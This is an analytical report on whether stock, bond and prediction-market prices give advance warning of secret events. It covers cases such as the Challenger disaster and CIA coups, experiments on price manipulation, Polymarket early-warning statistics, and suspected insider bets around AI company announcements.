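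Repeated checking also makes a chance finding more likely. If returns are purely random and someone compares their running total with the usual 5% threshold every week for 22 weeks, the total will rise above the threshold at least once about 13% of the time. With four unrelated companies, this will happen to at least one about 40% of the time. Lithium Corporation's total stayed above the threshold for several weeks, which is rarer, but earnings offered another, ordinary explanation. The company's 30 November report showed earnings of 26 cents per share for the first nine months, up from 3 cents a year earlier, and Struby notes that some traders may have known this in advance.

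Most importantly, Alchian was sure that a bomb was coming and that one of a handful of metals was in it, so even a blind guess would have been right about one time in four. Someone who had only noticed a small chemical company's shares rising in November 1953 would have had no reason to think of bombs. Alchian was also lucky that Lithium Corporation made little besides lithium. Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont produced candidate materials too, but Newhard leaves them out because they were too large and diversified for their shares to react.

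### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached traders eight minutes later. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) tracks the shares of the four main contractors through that day. So many people wanted to sell shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in them at 11:52. Morton Thiokol's shares closed down 11.9%, more than six times their usual daily standard deviation. Shares in the other three companies fell by no more than two standard deviations.

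| Company | Part of the shuttle | Change from 11:30 a.m. to 1 p.m. | Change over the whole day | Share of sales to NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −7.7% | −11.9% | 18% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −6.7% | −3.3% | 11% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −4.8% | −2.1% | 9% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −4.3% | −2.5% | 12% |

The official investigation took more than four months to reach the same conclusion. On 11 February the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that the seals in the boosters lose their resilience in the cold, and on 9 June a presidential commission named them as the cause.

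Maloney and Mulherin conclude that investors had identified the culprit within an hour. The trading halt supports this, but the prices support it less clearly. At 1 p.m. Thiokol's stock had fallen only one percentage point more than Martin Marietta's, and the large gap opened during the afternoon. That was still very fast, given that the next morning's New York Times reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta made.

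The blog post *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) objects that Thiokol's stock may have fallen further simply because the company depended more on the shuttle. Maloney and Mulherin had already considered this, and calculated that Thiokol's larger share of sales to NASA would explain a fall of about 4.5%, less than half of the actual fall. Their calculation assumes that profits are proportional to sales, but that assumption would have to be badly wrong for NASA sales to explain the whole difference.

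Thiokol's share price pointed to the cause soon after the explosion but gave no warning beforehand. Some of the company's engineers had known about the problem with the seals for at least a year. Thiokol had asked for help with it at an engineering conference three months before the launch, and its engineers recommended a delay on the morning of the launch. Yet Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading in Thiokol's shares before the explosion or on the days of earlier launches, and the shares were slightly up that morning.

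Even if every trader had known about the seals, the share price would hardly have shown it. If they had put the chance of disaster at 5%, the expected loss would have been 5% of 12%, or 0.6%, which is only a third of the share's usual daily movement. Share prices are therefore poor at revealing a small risk of a large event. A contract on whether the launch would fail could have shown the 5% directly.

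### Secret decisions to overthrow governments

The best evidence that secrets can move prices well before the public event comes from the Cold War. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) studied CIA attempts to overthrow governments that had seized property from listed companies. They included only attempts for which the planning documents are now public, which left five countries. The documents gave the dates of 22 secret events, mostly approvals of a coup or of funding for one, along with some cancellations. Companies usually got their property back after a successful coup, so their shares should have risen if news of an approval leaked.

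The stock prices did rise. For a hypothetical company that had lost all its assets to the government, the average *abnormal return* (the part not explained by general market movements) was 9.4% over the four days starting with an approval and 13.4% over 16 days. Real companies had lost 18% of their value on average, so the typical rise was only about 1.6% in four days. The table scales each country's result to a total loss and averages it over all the secret events there.

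| Country | Last secret event before the coup | Start of the coup | Days between | Four-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 11 July 1953 | 15 August 1953 | 35 | 7.4% |
| Guatemala | 19 April 1954 | 19 June 1954 | 61 | 16.5% |
| Congo | 18 January 1961 | 5 February 1961 | 18 | 22.7% |
| Cuba | 30 January 1961 | 15 April 1961 | 75 | −1.4% |
| Chile | 20 August 1973 | 11 September 1973 | 22 | 1.7% |

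The potential lead times are therefore weeks, or much longer for the first approvals. For example, President Nixon authorized a plan against Chile's President Allende three years before the coup. In the four countries where the coup succeeded, the estimated gains after secret approvals totaled roughly three times the gains from the coups themselves.

The result is unlikely to be a coincidence or a reaction to public news. When Dube and colleagues dropped every day on which the New York Times mentioned both the country and its leader, the effect grew to 12.5%. When they moved the dates by five to 40 days in either direction, no estimate exceeded 4%. Similar companies with no stake in the coups showed no significant effect.

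The study could not establish who traded, but there were many channels through which information could have leaked. For example, Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during most of these operations, had been a director of United Fruit, the company that stood to gain from the operation in Guatemala.

The results for Cuba and Chile are indistinguishable from zero. In Cuba's case, newspapers had reported so much about American hostility that investors may have already expected an approval, or they may have doubted that the invasion would succeed. Either belief can keep a secret decision from moving prices.

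### Bond markets and the outbreak of wars

Wars provide a larger sample, but markets have a less impressive record of anticipating them. Investors usually demand a higher yield from a government that might lose a war or stop paying its debts, so bond yields contain a rough estimate of the risk. *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) used yields to estimate how likely investors considered war before the conflicts of 1816 to 2007. It found that investors tended to underestimate the risk and reacted with surprise when war began.

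In *Pricing Conflict Risk*, Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) ask whether price swings after violence show that investors had misjudged the danger. The swings alone don't prove it, because even a sound forecast jumps when an unlikely event happens. If ten crises each carry a 30% risk of war, about three will end in war, and anyone who looks only at those three will think the forecasts were too low, even though 30% was the right estimate for all ten. A fair test of investors' judgment has to include the seven crises that ended peacefully.

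Bond prices gave less warning of the wars than an official would hope for, whether investors were careless or the wars were hard to predict.

*Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) finds that Nordic bond yields before the Second World War imply significant increases in perceived risk around major geopolitical events. This contradicts historians who had long held that few people in the region saw the war coming. But investors were responding to public events, so the yields are better evidence of how seriously they took the news than of hidden knowledge.

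Share prices show no clear reaction to many conflicts, even at the start. In *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict*, the US stock market reacted most strongly of the national markets studied, but it had positive abnormal returns at only 12% of conflict onsets. The tests have a 5% false-positive rate, so some of those reactions were probably due to chance.

### Cases chosen with hindsight

Economists still teach Alchian's story 70 years later because he was right. If beryllium shares had risen the most, RAND would have had little reason to suppress his memo. Nobody knows how many similar guesses failed. If 40 analysts each try to uncover a secret by picking the best performer among four shares, and the prices contain no information, about ten will be right by chance, and people will repeat their stories rather than the other 30.

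Luck is a less convincing explanation for the Challenger case, because the fall in Thiokol's stock was so extreme and because Maloney and Mulherin cite earlier research with similar results for airline crashes. But after the Challenger disaster, everyone knew when to look and which four companies to compare.

Dube and colleagues reduce the problem further by choosing their cases by a fixed rule, so their sample includes the failure in Cuba. But they had the CIA's dates and could average over 22 secret events to find an effect that would have been hard to see in any one of them. For United Fruit in Guatemala, the average four-day effect was 2.4%, while the standard deviation of its ordinary four-day returns was about 2.3%. For the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the figures were 2.3% and about 4.1%. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not have gone off for a typical approval in either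 country.

A more sensitive alarm would have gone off too often. Across the five countries, eight of the 22 secret events led to returns above the 90th percentile of earlier four-day returns, so an alarm set at that level would have had a recall of 36%. In Guatemala it would have caught three of the four events. But about a tenth of ordinary four-day periods also exceed the 90th percentile, and the Guatemalan sample covers 1,234 trading days, or about 300 such periods. Someone watching United Fruit's stock without access to the CIA's files would have seen roughly 30 false alarms and three real ones, a precision of about 9%. They would also have had to work out that the three real alarms were related to a coup.

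## Experiments and trading records: how false signals arise when one trader moves a price

Some of the roughly 30 false alarms in United Fruit's shares probably had no news behind them. A single large order can exhaust the best offers in a market and leave the price at a new level. How often this explains a sudden move depends on the market. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) links more than 95% of jumps in the whole stock market to news stories. A language model did the matching, and on most days some story might fit, so the true share could be lower. For single companies' shares, the paper cites research that found no identifiable news behind many jumps. A contract on one AI company's next model is more like a single company's shares than like the whole market.

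Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, estimated how much of the price change after a prediction-market trade lasts. In the median of 6,223 Polymarket markets, 45% of the change was permanent and 55% faded. They treat the permanent part as information, which can overstate how much information trades carry, because a price change can last even when the trader had none. Measuring how long such uninformed changes last requires knowing that the trader had no information, so researchers have paid people to distort prices or traded at random themselves.

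### Traders with a reason to distort

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) reports an experiment in which participants traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100. Each trader received a clue that ruled out one of the two wrong values, so the group knew the answer although no individual did. In some sessions, half the traders also earned a bonus for higher prices, which gave them a reason to bid too much regardless of their clue. They did bid more, but prices were about as accurate as in the other sessions because the traders without a bonus changed the price at which they would accept a trade, which offset the distortion.

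*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) tested people who, like an official watching a market, saw only the price and had to estimate an asset's value from it. Prices helped the observers, although they reflected only part of what the traders knew. When some traders had a stake in the observers' estimates, those traders tried to mislead the observers, but the estimates did not become measurably worse.

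A trader who tries to distort a price may even make it more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) analyzes a model like Kyle's in which one trader wants a particular price. This trader's orders are noise that other traders can profit from. That makes information more valuable, so more people acquire it. The argument only works if traders can acquire information, and outsiders may have no legal way to learn how well an unreleased AI model performs.

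In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers made too little use of market prices when some traders were trying to distort them. Suspicion of distortion led to worse decisions even when nobody was distorting prices.

### Election markets

On 15 October 2004, the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 points within minutes on the betting site TradeSports. The company confirmed that one investor's trades caused the drop. A week earlier, the price had fallen by little more than five points during a debate that many commentators thought Bush had lost. The drop caused by one trader was about eight times as large as the drop caused by real news, so an observer judging by size alone would have mistaken the trades for the more important news.

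But Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found no statistically significant effect three minutes after the selling ended. In a similar episode that September, the price dropped 13 points, and the effect disappeared after about 45 minutes.

They also examined betting on elections in New York between 1880 and 1944, when newspapers often accused party operatives of manipulating the odds. In presidential races, the odds moved by about 3.5 points on the day of an alleged attempt and returned to their earlier range within two days. These cases are weaker evidence because an outsider can't rule out that the bettors had real information about the race.

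To remove that doubt, one of the two researchers made 11 random trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, before the 2000 presidential election. The researcher used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back. The trades moved prices by an average of 4% in the first half hour. Half of that change had disappeared after two hours, and all of it after twelve.

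Iowa offered two contracts on the same election, one on who would win the popular vote and one on the candidates' vote shares. When the researcher traded in only one, the price of the other hardly moved, so other traders evidently did not treat the change as news. When the researcher traded in both, the effect on prices lasted about a day. There is good reason to doubt a shift in one contract if a closely related one does not move, but movement in both does not prove that traders are responding to news.

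### Random trades on Manifold

The most worrying result comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), a much larger experiment that randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. Rasooly and Rozzi raised the price by five points in one group, lowered it by five in another and left the third alone. Many of the questions concerned AI. The markets had 27 traders on average, and each had at least ten.

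Since chance decided which prices rose, any later gap between the raised and lowered groups must have come from the trades.

| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the shock left |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

The last row includes markets whose questions had already resolved, where the price no longer depends on anyone's trades. Without them, 59% of the shock remained.

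Busier markets recovered faster, as did those whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could look up an independent estimate.

| Feature of the market | Undone after a week, with the feature | Undone after a week, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |

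Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also could not assign these features at random, so something else about the busier markets might explain their faster recovery. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the shock was gone after a week.

Manifold's use of play money does not seem to explain why prices only partly recovered. During the experiment, users could turn the play money into donations to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment with four-point shocks in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the shock disappeared, compared with 51% in the main experiment.

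### Why the results disagree

Rasooly and Rozzi explain slow recovery with a model in which each trader bets according to their own estimate. After an artificial rise, some traders find the price too high and sell, but none of them wants to risk enough money to push it all the way back. In their simulation with 11 traders, only about 40% of the shock ever disappears. The price recovers more fully when there are more traders or when their estimates were closer together before the shock. If traders instead revise their own estimates towards the market price, less of the shock disappears, and if they adopt the price outright, none does.

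The laboratory traders knew the three possible values and had clues of their own, and voters and bettors can read polls. But someone who sees a question about AI move from 30% to 35% has little to check the move against, and might reasonably conclude that another trader has heard something. A five-point change is also believable, whereas a fall of 44 points in minutes gives others a reason to bet against it.

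The older studies could also have missed a small lasting effect. Eleven trades in two linked markets are too few to distinguish a lasting one-point shift from ordinary price movements during an election campaign. The Iowa evidence shows only that most of the effect disappeared quickly.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which one large trader has a mistaken estimate. The trader shifts the price roughly in proportion to their share of the money in the market, and the shift lasts longer when others follow the price or are slow to learn. The paper also mentions a French trader whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket in 2024. Trump won, so a very large bet by one person isn't necessarily a mistake.

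### When newspapers quote the odds

A false shift can do more harm if the press repeats it. The investor behind the 2004 fall in Bush's price put up about $20,000, and the Wall Street Journal and other papers covered the fall. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that a full-page advertisement in the Journal would have cost $200,000.

In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied how often this happens. They combined 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. They then searched for price moves of at least five points while trading was unusually one-sided for that market. They found 44,976, or about 60 a day, which is more than any official could investigate.

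In the three days after such a move, journalists quoted the market's odds about 33% more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks. The comparison adjusts for the number of articles that might have quoted the odds, so heavier election coverage alone does not count as greater interest in them.

A price move that comes before news coverage may not have caused it. Suppose a court ruling removes a candidate from the ballot. Traders react within minutes, and the next morning's articles describe the ruling and quote the new odds. The price moved first, but the ruling prompted both the trades and the articles, and newspapers would have covered it without a prediction market.

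Ibrahim and Zaki checked this in two ways. Markets with a large move received more citations than similar markets on the same topic in the same week, and the increase was still 27% when they counted only citations from later days. But neither check rules out an event that affects one market much more than its neighbours, as the court ruling would. Better evidence would come from cases where the displayed odds changed for a technical reason while the news stayed the same.

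A market's existing prominence predicted citations much better than the size of the move did, which limits the danger from obscure contracts. In the least prominent fifth of markets, the typical five-point move came with about $5,200 of one-sided trading, but journalists quoted only 0.55% of such markets within a week. In the most prominent fifth, the figures were about $57,000 and 6.9%. Dividing the amount of one-sided trading by the citation rate gives $0.7 million to $1.0 million per quoted market across all five groups.

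That figure is not what it would cost to buy coverage. A trader who moves a price still owns the contracts and can sell them, so the real loss might be much smaller. But many of the quoted moves probably followed real news, and journalists might be less likely to quote a move that didn't.

News coverage also makes a market more prominent, which can lead to more coverage. Several American news organizations, including CNN and the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, now have data agreements with prediction markets. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that the more the public trusts market forecasts, the more a wealthy partisan gains by distorting them.

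Waiting for two forecast series to agree is a less reliable safeguard when one series can influence the other. If one trader pushes up a contract on a new AI model, a newspaper quotes the odds, and readers then raise their forecasts on Metaculus, the two series will agree even though the only new information is that one person bought contracts. An analyst who later searches for the first press report might even record the trader's push as a successful warning, because the price rose before the report appeared.

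### Checking a shift on an AI question

False shifts can last on AI questions because few people trade on them, no poll or daily measurement corrects the price, and many take years to resolve. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would resolve after 2025 because very long-run questions are less typical of other platforms, but they note that such questions may be relatively easy to move. Their estimates may therefore understate how easily one trader could move a contract on what AI will do by 2030.

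Polymarket prices on AI contracts also appear easy to move. In the technology category, which includes more than AI, a typical five-point change came with about $8,100 of one-sided trading, compared with $110,000 in sports. Ibrahim and Zaki counted 3,725 sudden one-sided moves in the category over two years, about five a day. Journalists quoted the market in the week after only about 25 of them (0.7%). The link between moves and citations was positive in 2024 but slightly negative in 2025, perhaps because reporters cover product announcements directly and don't need the odds. The main risk with AI contracts is therefore that an official who watches the price directly will mistake one person's trade for news.

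A price rise is better evidence when many accounts bought than when a single order caused it. Anyone can check how many accounts traded on Polymarket, because a public blockchain records every trade. But one person can use several accounts, and trading is very concentrated. According to Qin and Yang, 1% of the accounts that accept existing offers make up 70% of the volume traded by such accounts.

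A price shift is harder to interpret when one large trader caused it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites evidence that an excess of large buy or sell orders predicts later price changes, which suggests that some large traders know more than others. Qin and Yang found little sign of this in final outcomes, where runs of at least three large trades in the same direction were right 50.2% of the time, no more often than the average trade. But that measure ignores the price. Someone who buys at 10 cents and wins 20% of the time has excellent information, despite being wrong in four cases out of five. A test for trading on inside knowledge therefore needs to take the price into account.

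Heavy trading volume makes a shift more credible, but reported totals can be inflated. Polymarket's raw records total $60.9 billion, but only $28.6 billion remains after Qin and Yang remove entries created by the platform's own routing. Some of the remaining volume may be *wash trading*, in which people trade to make a market look busy without really changing who bears the risk. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) tries to screen this out by excluding buyers who trade with very few partners, such as an account that splits its trades equally between two others. Comparing a contract's volume with its own past is safer than comparing it with the volume of other contracts.

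As in Iowa, the most useful comparison is with a related contract that should also have moved. If a contract on a company's next model jumps while those on its rivals and on the release date stay still, one trader is a likely explanation. Agreement between venues is weaker evidence that a jump reflects real news, because their prices are not independent. A Metaculus median may stay still because it updates slowly, or move because new forecasters have arrived.

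Waiting half a day to see whether a shift lasted would have exposed most of the false ones in Iowa, but in a market like those on Manifold, even waiting a week helps very little. Rasooly and Rozzi's standard errors imply that a price there ordinarily changes by about five points in a week (one standard deviation). After a week, an uninformed five-point shift has shrunk to 3.75 points on average, while one based on real news should still be five. That difference of 1.25 points is too small, compared with the ordinary changes, to reliably tell the two apart.

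Suppose an observer sees 100 upward shifts of five points, 20 of them based on news, and keeps only those where the forecast is still more than about 4.4 points above its starting level a week later. If the forecast's ordinary changes follow a bell curve, about 11 of the 20 real signals and 36 of the 80 false ones will pass. The share of real signals rises only from 20% to 23%, and the observer has waited a week and discarded nearly half of the real ones.

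## Large samples of prediction-market prices: how often they warned before the news

Polymarket's public trading record lets researchers check thousands of events instead of a few famous ones. In March 2025 the company reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before a market resolved, counting a market as correct if its price was on the right side of 50%. But by September 2026, 74% of Polymarket's settled yes-or-no markets had resolved No, so accuracy could be high even if prices rarely gave early warning of the events that did happen.

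Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) measured recall in *Whether Is Not When*. They counted how many of the events that happened had a contract price of at least 50% at a given time before the first public report.

The American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how accuracy and recall can differ. A week earlier, 25 Polymarket contracts on whether the US would strike by a given date were still open. The seven with deadlines before the strike were all priced below 50%, and they resolved No. Of the other 18, which resolved Yes, only eight were priced above 50%. Accuracy was therefore 15 out of 25, or 60%, while recall was 8 out of 18, or 44%.

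### How far ahead prices moved

The data cover 1.24 billion trades in 2.37 million markets between November 2022 and September 2026. Fan and colleagues started with 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts and kept those that resolved Yes and could be settled by a single news report. They counted contracts settled by the same occurrence as one event, and excluded elections and anything scheduled in advance.

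An AI agent with web search dated each event by looking twice for the earliest report that met the contract's rules. If the two searches gave different dates, a third search determined which to use. Fan and colleagues discarded events whose dates remained doubtful, which left 208. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, because traders know the dates of these decisions in advance.

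One day before the first report, 56% of the geopolitical events had a price of at least 50%, compared with all 51 rate decisions. A week before, the figures were 43% and 98%. The rate decisions are an easy benchmark because a central bank chooses from a few options on a scheduled day and usually hints at its choice beforehand. The share of events priced at 50% or more also varied widely by type of event.

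| Type of event | Number of events | Median price one day before |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, meetings and calls | 61 | 97% |
| Sanctions and diplomatic measures | 18 | 76% |
| Military strikes | 49 | 32% |
| Ceasefires | 22 | 32% |

The 43% excludes 76 of the 208 events because their most heavily traded contract opened less than a week beforehand. Counting all 76 as misses lowers recall a week ahead to about 27%, though some may have had a less heavily traded contract open earlier. The sample also excludes events for which nobody wrote a contract, and a truly unexpected advance in AI could easily be one of those.

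Many prices rose very late. The share of prices at 50% or more reached 64% six hours before the first report and 78% one minute before. Leaks could explain this, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the AI agent may have missed earlier reports. Their dates for the first reports are precise to hours rather than minutes, so the figures for one day and one week before are more reliable.

Fan and colleagues found no sign that contracts with higher trading volume gave earlier warnings, after allowing for the type of event and the deadline. Asterisk reports a similar result for accuracy in a broader set of questions on Kalshi and Polymarket, but only for markets that lasted less than 90 days. In markets that lasted at least 90 days, higher volume went with better accuracy.

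This makes it harder to blame thin trading alone for Kalshi's failure to anticipate the Omicron wave. Its little-traded contract on German case numbers stood at 3% a week beforehand. One such miss proves little, since events given a 3% chance should happen about three times in a hundred if the forecasts are sound. But Asterisk reports several big misses among these contracts, and no hospital system or disease agency seems to have used them. By contrast, traders put more than $529 million into contracts on the timing of American strikes on Iran and the fate of its supreme leader, according to Quartz. The contract for a strike by 28 February still stood at 7% the day before. Even a heavily traded market gives no warning if the people who know what is coming aren't trading, or if nobody knows yet.

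### Whether and when

Even with the price at 7%, contracts with deadlines a month or more after the strike stood above 50%, so traders had not stopped expecting one. Across all the events, the median price one day beforehand was 10% for contracts that expired within a day after the event and 78% for those with at least 90 days left.

Polymarket often lists the same question with many deadlines, such as 63 for a strike on Iran in 2026. Fan and colleagues call such a set of contracts a *deadline ladder*. A strike by 28 February is also a strike by 31 December, so prices should rise as the deadline moves later, and the whole ladder can serve as one forecast of the date. They split that forecast into two parts:

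F(*d*) = π × G(*d*)

Here F(*d*) is the probability that the event happens by deadline *d*, and π is the probability that it happens by the last deadline on the ladder. G(*d*) is the probability that it happens by *d* if it happens at all.

On 21 February, the contract for 28 February stood at 0.20, the one for 31 March at 0.63 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. So π was 0.75, and G was 0.20/0.75 = 0.27 for the end of February and 0.63/0.75 = 0.84 for the end of March. Traders thought a strike was likely that year and, if it came, would most probably come in March. Someone who looked only at the February contract could have concluded that traders thought a strike was unlikely.

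To measure how much information prices carried about each part, Fan and colleagues took the logarithm of the probability that the ladder gave to the actual outcome, which turns the product into a sum. If the ladder had consisted of just these three contracts, its score for 21 February would have been log₂ 0.20 = −2.3, with −0.4 from π and −1.9 from G. The researchers then compared each part with a forecast that lacked the information. For timing, this forecast used the market's own π but gave every remaining day the same chance.

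On 21 February, such a forecast would have put only about 3% on a strike by the end of the month. The market's 20% was far better, so prices that day contained some information about the date. They usually contained much less. Over 12,573 *ladder-days* (one ladder on one day), prices provided 0.25 bits per day about whether the event would happen and 0.04 about when, where one bit means doubling the probability given to the right answer. About one eighth of the information was about timing, and the uncertainty range for the timing estimate includes zero.

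The exact fraction depends on the mix of questions, because a ladder whose event never happens adds nothing to the timing score, and such ladders made up two thirds of the ladder-days. But even when an event did follow, prices gave only 0.11 bits of information about its timing. That raises the probability of the right period by about 8%, for example from 10% to 10.8%. Days when prices already put the event at 50% or more supplied 96% of the timing information. When π was below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than the reference forecast did.

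The prices for Iran were wrong in both directions. On 14 January, the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 78%, but no strike came by then. The contract for 28 February stood near 60% on 30 January, then fell to 7% the day before the strike. An embassy that evacuated on 14 January would have left more than six weeks early. If it had waited for the February price to rise back above 50% after its fall, its staff would still have been in place when the strike came.

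### Reading a warning from the whole ladder

An official usually wants to know whether something will happen soon, and the contracts rarely have exactly the right deadline. Fan and colleagues fill the gaps by assuming the same chance for each day between two deadlines. With the three contracts above, the probability of a strike within two weeks of 21 February, that is by 7 March, comes to

1 − 0.80 × (0.37/0.80)^(7/31) = 33%

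where 0.80 and 0.37 are the probabilities of no strike by the end of February and the end of March. Someone who instead took the next available contract, for 31 March, would have read 63%, because that price also includes the chance of a strike later in March.

Fan and colleagues tested both readings as warnings of an event within seven days. Such an event followed 494 of the 12,573 ladder-days, or 3.9%. The last column is calculated from their results.

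| Reading | When it warns | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract | At 50% or more | 43.5% | 24.1% | About 680 |
| Whole ladder | At 50% or more | 18.8% | 44.5% | About 120 |
| Single contract | At the level that catches half the events | 50% | 21.1% | About 920 |
| Whole ladder | At the level that catches half the events | 50% | 26.5% | About 690 |

At equal recall, the ladder is only moderately better. Its precision of 26.5% is nearly seven times the base rate of 3.9%, which is useful to someone who can respond easily. For a disruptive response such as an evacuation, about three false alarms for each correct one may be too many. Even perfect forecasts would produce some false alarms. A machine-learning model that Fan and colleagues trained on other ladders did no better than the simple formula.

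These figures are based on fewer independent events than ladder-days, because one event can be counted on seven consecutive days. The study's 338 ladders also all belong to 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran. The figures cover only one platform and one subject.

### Accounts that seemed to know

Traders made and lost more money on when events would happen ($836 million) than on whether they would ($662 million). Prices still contained little information about the dates, although some traders may have known them.

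*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new accounts that together earned about $1.2 million on the strike of 28 February. One made about $553,000 after placing its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. If the buyer was an insider, someone was already trading on inside information, but an alarm set at 50% would not have alerted an official at that point.

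Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for possible informed trading. They scored each account's trading in each market on five features: bet size compared with other people's bets, bet size compared with the trader's own habits, profitability, closeness to the event, and how one-sided the trading was. The 210,718 cases they flagged won 69.9% of the time and earned about $143 million in unusual profits. The screen favours winners because profitability is one of the five features. Mitts stresses in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that it is only a statistical screen and can't show how any trader got their information.

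The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by Michelle Kendler-Kretsch and David Szakonyi, defines a longshot bet as at least $2,500 staked within an hour at a price of 35 cents or less. Such bets won 14% of the time across Polymarket as a whole, but 52% of the time on military and defence questions. Bets at those prices should win at most 35% of the time. But one surprise can settle many contracts at once, as the February strike did with 18, so a few surprises could account for much of the excess.

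The Collective's study of the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 is more suggestive. Polymarket had contracts with deadlines on successive days, and the strikes came on a Saturday evening. Traders placed 19 longshot bets, worth $164,292, on the Saturday, Sunday and Monday contracts, mostly in the last hours before the strikes. Eight accounts made $1.8 million. The Thursday and Friday contracts attracted one such bet, though people who were only guessing would presumably have bet on those days too.

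In August, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective published a follow-up. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) sorted 12,355 accounts that had made longshot bets. It labelled 556 of them "Orcas", its term for likely insiders, and found 152 active in military markets. To qualify, an account had to bet in fewer than 100 markets on at most two topics and win more than 75% of its longshot bets (Task & Purpose, 2026). The 152 military accounts won 97.2% of the time on average and made $8 million, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

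That win rate is less impressive than it sounds, because accounts needed a high win rate to be labeled Orcas. Many Orcas won a bet soon after joining and then disappeared, and luck can produce many such accounts. If 4,000 people each made a single longshot bet and 14% won, 560 would have perfect records. The April study has a fairer comparison. In markets that voters decide, where inside knowledge is rare, 11% of longshot bettors had perfect or nearly perfect records, compared with 18% in markets that a government or another institution decides. The difference could reflect insiders, but it is much smaller than you would expect from the 97.2% win rate.

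The Orca label also leaves out Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the American soldier charged with using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, because he built up his position more slowly. He has pleaded not guilty. Suspicious bets can also have innocent explanations. In *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, Abrams (2026) found that a trader's wider history suggested other reasons for some winning bets on Senate races.

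Even if many of these traders were insiders, watching them may not help. Fan and colleagues used current prices to predict whether an event would happen within three days, then added the recent purchases of four groups: new accounts, the largest accounts, accounts with a record of skill at timing, and everyone else. No group's purchases improved the predictions, and adding all four groups together made them slightly worse.

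This does not contradict the evidence of insider trading. Fan and colleagues took one reading a day, at midnight GMT, so a bet placed 71 minutes before the news would usually fall between readings. Their result is stronger evidence against an advantage of days than against one of minutes. Insiders' purchases also push up the price, and other traders quickly copy them. The Arizona Daily Star reports that when an Orca bet on American military action hours before the June 2025 strikes, an automated account followed with $200,000 and another large trader with $100,000. By the time an observer identifies the suspicious account, the price may already reflect the trader's information.

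### Suspicious bets on AI companies

Staff at AI companies have similar opportunities. OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message obtained by Wired and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes well-timed bets on a new OpenAI model in December 2025.

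In the largest case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a Google software engineer used confidential search data to bet on the company's annual Year in Search rankings (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*).

| Event | Suspicious trades | Lead time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI, November 2023 | One new account, profit over $16,000 | Days | The account never bet again |
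| Launch of OpenAI's browser, October 2025 | 13 new accounts, $309,486 staked | Up to 40 hours | Nobody publicly identified |
| Google's Year in Search, December 2025 | One account, about $2.75 million staked, profit about $1.2 million | Up to seven weeks | Criminal and civil charges on 27 May 2026 |
| Release of GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Four accounts, profit over $13,000 | Up to about a week | Nobody publicly identified |
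| Undisclosed, OpenAI | One employee, amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | Dismissal |

The lead times are long enough to be useful. Before the browser launch, the 13 accounts staked 38 times the one-sided trading that typically comes with a five-point price change in Polymarket's technology markets. Someone watching for new accounts or a price jump could well have noticed the buying.

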